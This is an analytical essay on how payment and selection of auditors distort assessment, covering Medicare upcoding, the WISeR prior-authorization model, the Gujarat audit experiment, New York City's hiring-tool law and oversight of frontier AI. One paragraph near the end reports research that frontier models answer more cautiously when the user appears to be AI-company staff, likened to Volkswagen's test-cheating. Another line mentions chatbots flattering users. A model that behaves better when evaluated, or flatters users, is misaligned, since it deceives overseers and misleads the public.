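About half of Medicare's members get their coverage from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. The government pays insurers more for sicker members so that insurers have less reason to avoid them. Each diagnosis adds to a member's *risk score*, which multiplies a base payment. If the base is $12,000 a year, a diagnosis that raises the score from 1.0 to 1.3 brings the insurer another $3,600. In Original Medicare, the government pays hospitals and doctors directly. Most payments to doctors there do not depend on diagnoses, so doctors have less reason to record every one.

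Different kinds of people choose the two systems, so comparing the systems' average scores does not show how much of the difference is due to coding. Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton solved this problem in *Upcoding: Evidence from Medicare on Squishy Risk Adjustment* (2020) by looking at the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county, whichever system they were in.

Suppose a county's Medicare population has a true average score of 1.0 and the share in private plans grows from 20% to 40%. If people keep the same score when they move, the county's average stays at 1.0, even if only healthy people move. But if private plans record scores 10% higher for the same people, the average rises from about 1.02 to 1.04. Researchers can therefore use growth in private plans to estimate the coding difference without measuring how healthy the plans' members are.

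Geruso and Layton found that private plans produced risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in Original Medicare. On a $12,000 payment, that is an extra $720 to $1,920 a year. The method assumes that a county's population did not become sicker just as private plans grew there. The timing supports this assumption, because scores depend on the previous year's diagnoses and the county averages rose a year after people joined private plans. The difference was larger where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated, as expected, since doctors make the diagnoses.

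A higher score does not prove fraud, because a private plan may record a real illness that a doctor in Original Medicare had no reason to write down, and finding it may help the patient. But the government still pays more for the same person. To compensate, Medicare now reduces all private plans' scores by 5.9%. This recovers some of the money but leaves each insurer's incentive largely intact, since any extra diagnosis still raises its payment. It also penalises insurers that code no more intensively than Original Medicare does.

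### WISeR pays reviewers from the savings

In January 2026 the Innovation Center began testing a new incentive for the companies that review treatment requests. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers treatments such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. It operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is scheduled to run until the end of 2031.

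There is a reasonable case for more review. Original Medicare pays for each service, so doctors can earn more by providing treatment that patients do not need. CMS cites an estimate that the programme spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022.

Under WISeR, a doctor can ask one of six technology companies for approval before treating a patient, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays it. The company can use AI to approve a request, but a clinician must review every denial. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, explains that Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews. WISeR companies instead get a percentage of the money Medicare saves, up to 20% according to the digital-rights group EFF, quoted by Courthouse News.

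For each denial that stands, the payment is roughly

company's share × average past claim × (1 − usual denial rate)

The last term allows for claims that ordinary contractors would have denied anyway. If the share is 20%, the average claim is $1,000 and contractors used to deny 3% of such claims, the company earns $194 for each denial. It earns nothing when it approves a request or when a doctor stops offering a treatment, so the formula rewards denied requests rather than better decisions by doctors.

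CMS saw the danger and added several safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it discourages | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician reviews every denial | Automatic denials | The clinician works for the company and may defer to the AI |
| One payment per patient, treatment and provider in 120 days | Repeated denials of the same request | The first denial still pays |
| CMS takes the payment back after a successful appeal | Denials that doctors will contest | Wrong denials that nobody contests still pay |
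| Quality scores affect pay | Slow or inaccurate decisions | A low score may cost less than extra denials bring in |
| Audits and corrective action plans | Persistent failures | They depend on how quickly CMS notices and acts |

Taking back the payment for a wrong denial leaves the company with nothing, the same as it earns for a correct approval, so the quality adjustment has to provide most of the deterrent. Low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, according to records that EFF obtained through a lawsuit. A company that loses 10% of its pay can make up the loss by denying about 11% more requests, if those denials are not overturned. CMS can also withhold payment or end a company's contract, which is probably a stronger deterrent if the company expects CMS to do it.

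### What the first evaluation found

CMS plans an independent, federally funded evaluation of WISeR's effects on total spending and quality, and the companies must cooperate with it. CMS also intends to monitor whether patients denied a treatment later have surgery, take more pain medication or are hospitalised. These are the right outcomes to watch, because Medicare's refusal to cover a cheap injection could lead to an expensive operation.

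Outside researchers published results first. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the use of these treatments in the six states with their use elsewhere over the first six months, using electronic health records. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the raw changes:

| Treatments | WISeR states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
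| Other treatments that WISeR covers | −22% | −4% |
| Treatments CMS planned to cover but did not | −2% | +5% |

The last row covers treatments outside WISeR, which should also have fallen if something else, such as a shortage of doctors, had reduced treatment in these states. They showed no statistically significant change. Even if the seven-point gap between the states were real, it would explain little more than a third of the gaps in the other rows. The records also include people who are not on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients alone may well be larger.

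The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the study could not determine whether patients needed the treatment they missed. The drop in use shrank between the first and second quarters. Doctors may have learned to write better requests, or patients may have received in spring the injections they should have had in winter. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that, in an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

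Long waits also harm patients whose treatment the companies eventually approve. The Office of Sen. Cantwell describes a retired mailman in Washington State whose back pain kept him from leaving the house. He waited more than seven weeks for approval of a steroid injection, and could walk again after having it. An evaluation that counted only final decisions would record his case as an approval and leave out the delay.

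Some of the trouble came from a rushed launch. Hanson reports that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies within three months. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the promised three. The company there, Genzeon, said it took "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes.

The denial figures are harder to explain as start-up problems. EFF's records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix in Washington State, denied more than it approved. In Texas, companies initially approved 62% of requests, and human review raised that to 84%, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by AASM, a professional association for sleep medicine. More than half of the requests that failed at first were therefore approved later. This suggests many patients waited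 unnecessarily, though some first requests may have lacked paperwork.

This evidence doesn't show how much the payment rule itself contributes to denials. WISeR introduced prior authorization, AI review and a share of the savings all at once, so a comparison with other states measures their combined effect. The ambulance model can't isolate the payment rule's effect either, because ordinary contractors did those reviews and had no share in the savings. CMS could isolate it by paying companies a flat fee in randomly chosen areas and comparing denials there with denials in areas where companies share the savings.

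Comparing the companies provides a weaker test. Before the launch, Innovaccer, the company in Ohio, told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. If treatment fell as much in Ohio during that time as in Washington State, paperwork and uncertainty probably caused more of the drop than denials did. For a proper comparison, evaluators need the figures that members of Congress requested in a June letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), including how often doctors appeal and what share of denied requests end in a paid claim.

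Evaluators also need to know how many denials were wrong. Doctors with no stake in the savings could review a random sample of approved and denied requests without seeing the companies' decisions. CMS plans to audit decisions against Medicare's coverage rules, and publishing the results would provide much of this evidence.

Evaluators may not get the six years they were promised. In May, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the WISeR notice to Congress before it took effect. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal the model. A House committee had already approved a spending bill that would have cut off the model's funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026. If Congress ends the model then, evaluators will have less than a year of data, some of it from months when some of the companies'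 systems were unfinished.

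## Who appoints, pays and checks the assessor

The companies that review Medicare treatments under WISeR earn more when they deny more. An auditor is usually tempted to be lenient instead, because the firm it examines chooses it, pays it and can replace it the next year. Suppose the call centre pays an outside auditor to check whether agents cut off callers. The auditor makes a profit of $10,000 a year from the contract and expects to keep the contract for another five years, for a total of $50,000. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%, writing one reduces the auditor's expected profit by 40% of $50,000, or $20,000.

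An auditor who issues a false clean report is penalised only if someone finds out. If the auditor gains $20,000 from the false report and the chance of exposure is 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million to make honesty the more profitable choice. If an inspector re-examined one audit in five and always recognised a false one, a penalty of just over $100,000 would be enough.

### The Gujarat experiment

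The best evidence on whether auditors respond to these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants in the state with high pollution potential have had to commission an audit every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to both the plant and the regulator.

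Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that audit reports were unreliable, even though the system already had safeguards that looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants under this system paid an average of 24,000 rupees (a little under $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

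The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to private audits in two heavily polluted regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. It had four parts:

| Change | How it worked | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Each plant had to use the auditor that the researchers drew for it | Plants shop for a lenient auditor |
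| Fixed fee from a central pool | 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit | Auditors skip measurements they can't afford |
| Re-measurement | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks | Auditors keep the higher fee and invent the readings |
| Pay for accuracy, in the second year only | 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the rest | Auditors lose little by being careless |

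Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Under the new system, the rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers still found the improvement when they compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so the new system did not work by attracting more honest people. Whether an auditor told the truth about a plant depended on who had hired them and whether anyone would check.

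Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves and found that these plants' average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Both groups faced the same legal limits, so more credible audits seem to have been enough to reduce emissions.

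### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment could not measure how much each part contributed. A regulator that wanted to copy only the cheapest part would have no estimate of its effect. The researchers have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying for accuracy improved reports further in the second year.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even if some of their readings were repeated. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could secretly pay the auditor extra. This reasoning is convincing, and it counts against reforms that adopt only one part, such as a requirement that companies change auditors every few years, similar to one Gujarat already had.

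The result also depended on local conditions. The regulator punished plants when it had evidence of violations, so an accurate report had consequences. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day of the visit. Honest audits cost nearly twice what plants had been paying. The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries, though the conflict of interest they studied is much the same wherever the client pays the auditor.

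### More inspectors can mean more leniency

Evidence from vehicle inspections suggests that competition among auditors favours the bad ones when customers want leniency. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private inspection stations in New York State. Drivers choose where to have their car tested, and most want it to pass.

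Stations with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, presumably because those drivers had other stations to go to. Restrictions on prices seem to have made this worse, since a station that can't lower its price can still attract customers with an easier test. These are correlations, and the number of stations in an area is not random. But they fit the Gujarat results, and Duflo and colleagues cite a similar pattern in credit ratings. A comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors, found their ratings differed more where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

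Competition favors assessors who give their customers what they want, so it would probably help if the people who rely on an audit chose the auditor, as investors do when they pay for a rating. If the audited company chooses, a larger market of assessors may give it more chances to find a lenient one. X, for example, changed its EU auditor after a negative opinion, although nothing in the public record shows that the opinion was the reason.

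### New York City's hiring-tool law

The easiest way for a company to avoid an unfavourable audit is to decide that it doesn't need one. A New York City law, passed in 2021 and in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had an independent bias audit in the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

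The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or how often it gives them an above-average score. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an *impact ratio*. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, which employment lawyers often treat as the lowest acceptable figure. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

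Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if its output "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer might rank candidates by adding a software score worth 40% to an interview score worth 60%. The software score could easily determine who gets the job, but the employer could reasonably conclude that no audit is needed.

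For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may have broken the law, but others may not have used such tools or may have decided that theirs were outside its scope. Because an outsider can't tell these cases from violations, the researchers call the result "null compliance".

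Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a worse result had a reason to stop using the tool, decide that the law did not cover it, or not publish the audit. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

The city did little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reported on how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors called the city's information line to complain about a hiring tool, staff misdirected most of the calls.

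Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants learn about the software from a notice that the employer may have decided not to post. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a 2026 article from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, concludes that the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law also did not address applicants' behaviour. If a tool rewards certain keywords, applicants will put them in their CVs whether or not they have the skills, and impact ratios would not reveal this if every group did it equally.

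### The White House accord

The United States is now adopting outside assessment for *frontier* models, the most capable AI systems. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
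2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This structure is reasonable and resembles the way banks separate model developers, validators and auditors, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In early December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

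The accord leaves the choice of assessor to the company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that the accord also does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the criticism is correct. The 2011 guidance for American banks was more specific about who should challenge a model.

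An auditor working under the accord would have little reason to look for incentive effects, because its job is to assess controls on dangerous capabilities and alignment. The auditor could interpret "alignment" broadly enough to cover a chatbot that flatters people because they rate flattery highly, but the four layers don't mention how a model changes the behaviour of its users, or of workers whose employers adopt it.

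### State laws and federal testing

State laws on frontier AI are binding, but most of them require disclosure rather than audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

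According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Using a separate company as the auditor will not be enough to make these audits reliable. Gujarat's private auditors were separate companies from the plants they audited, and their audits were still unreliable. Reliability will depend more on whether a developer can drop an auditor after a critical report and whether anyone repeats part of the auditor's work.

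An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 set up a framework under which the federal government vets the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their release (Newsday, 2026). Developers do not choose the tester, which removes the main conflict of interest, but they do choose whether to take part. Semafor reported that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework. In September a coalition of advocates asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy has some justification when a test involves, for instance, instructions for making a weapon, but it is harder to justify for the rules on who tests what.

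Several proposals in Congress would give outside assessment a legal basis, though none had become law by early December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, groups independent verification with transparency and whistleblower protection. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, three later proposals rely more on the government: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

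### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, were starting to get much the same access as the company's own staff. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Anthropic's reason for this arrangement is that it can't publish all its evidence, because some would help malicious people and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Letting evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions is a sensible solution.

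Critics interviewed for Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September article in Scientific American, objected to the plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set out that month. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warned that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Psychological research that Duflo and colleagues cite also suggests that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and it's hard to see how they could get it without spending time with the staff.

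Redaction is also disputed. Amodei's plan lets Anthropic remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Edwards expects commercial and political considerations to influence redactions anyway. Outsiders could judge this better if evaluators had the right to say publicly when a redaction removed something that affected their conclusions.

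A model's behaviour may also depend on who is evaluating it. In August the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and give more cautious answers to staff of AI companies. An evaluator using an employee's account could therefore see better behaviour than the public does, much as Volkswagen's software made its cars' exhaust cleaner during laboratory tests.

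AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, not be owned or governed by frontier companies, do no other significant business with them, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree. Some supporters would presumably carry out such evaluations themselves, so they have an interest in the rules too.

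Such a condition could be difficult to apply to Accenture, for example, which has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help other businesses use Anthropic's models. Whether this disqualifies Accenture depends on what counts as "significant" business, which the company hiring the evaluator currently decides. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks more generally whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

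The forum's ban on payment for particular findings is necessary, but it would not have solved Gujarat's problem. An auditor on a fixed fee can still lose next year's fee. A nonprofit that depends on a developer for access has a similar weakness even if it takes no money, because the developer can end the research by withdrawing access.

### How the arrangements compare

The table compares five arrangements that are already in use or in force.

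| Arrangement | Who picks the assessor | Access | What the public sees | Effects on users' or workers' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | The employer or the tool's vendor | Data on whom the tool selected or how it scored them | A summary of the bias audit, if the employer decides that the law applies | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | None guaranteed | How far outside evaluators took part | Not covered |
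| White House accord | The developer | None specified | No publication specified; findings go to a board committee | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic | Like an employee's, for METR | METR's results, with some redactions | Not a stated aim |
| June 2026 executive order | The federal government | Up to a month before release, if the developer takes part | Framework unpublished as of September | Not covered; national security only |

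Assessors get much better access under Anthropic's programme than under New York City's law, but Anthropic can end the programme at any time. None of the five arrangements gives the choice of assessor to a body that is independent of the company and that the company can't refuse.

### Rules for the auditors

Desai's list of requirements for accredited auditors covers minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of their work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another commentary by someone in the business, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The going price for an audit in Gujarat was too low to cover the measurements, which supports this argument. But Gujarat's auditors were certified and had the right degrees, and they still filed false reports.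 Accreditation can exclude people who don't know how to do an audit, but it does much less to stop skilled auditors from misreporting when they have a reason to.

Civil-society groups worry more about what an audit covers. CDT warns that badly designed assessments could miss the harms that affect people most and do more to protect AI companies than the public. A company with a clean opinion on narrow criteria can show it to customers, courts and regulators, who may not check what the audit covered. This seems the more serious risk for incentive effects, because hardly any current criteria include them.

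Developers' objections about secrecy and cost are partly right. An auditor with access to several competitors could leak one company's methods to another, and a stolen model could do great harm. Confidentiality agreements and secure rooms on the company's premises reduce these risks without giving the company control over the conclusions. Even Desai accepts that expensive audits could shut smaller developers out of the market. Limiting the strictest rules to the largest companies, as the Illinois law does, mostly solves that problem.

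Others prefer to leave the matter to the companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, although it leaves other questions unanswered. A voluntary scheme can start within months and change as the technology does, and by the end of January 2027 the accord may have produced more audits of frontier developers than any law. But a company can also stop taking part when an audit becomes inconvenient.

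The best argument for government testers is that they don't need the company's business. But there may be too few of them. The FAA had only a small office to oversee Boeing's delegated staff, and an AI regulator would have to recruit from a small group of experts whom the companies can pay far more. A government may also want its country's companies to succeed. One compromise is for the regulator to choose and pay private assessors and have its own staff repeat a sample of their work, which would take fewer government experts than doing every audit. Researchers used a similar arrangement in Gujarat.

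### Copying Gujarat for incentive effects

Some parts of the Gujarat system would transfer easily. A regulator could charge large developers or platforms a levy, choose an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, and let the company object only over a documented conflict of interest. Random selection would make less difference at first than it did in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year, because few organisations can now evaluate a frontier model.

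A second team can check a pollution reading by repeating it within a couple of weeks, but it may take months to find out again whether a ranking makes creators more hostile or a chatbot makes people less willing to apologise, and by then both the system and its users may have changed. The second team could instead repeat the parts of the work that don't go out of date, by drawing a random fifth of the auditor's records, classifying them again without seeing the auditor's labels, and rerunning the analysis from the raw logs.

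Suppose the call centre's auditor listens to 500 very short calls and reports that agents cut off 20 of the callers, or 4%. The second team listens to 100 of the same calls and finds that agents cut off 15 callers. If the auditor's figure were right, the team should have found about four. An auditor who knows that the second team will check the calls, and that next year's fee depends on how much the two results differ, has a good reason to listen carefully.

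The auditor also needs to be told the right thing to measure. Gujarat's auditors had a fixed list of pollutants with legal limits. Anyone who wants an honest audit of incentive effects has to specify equivalent measures, such as the share of callers who ring back, injuries per hour worked or the time minors spend on an app at night. They also have to decide in advance what will happen if the results are bad.
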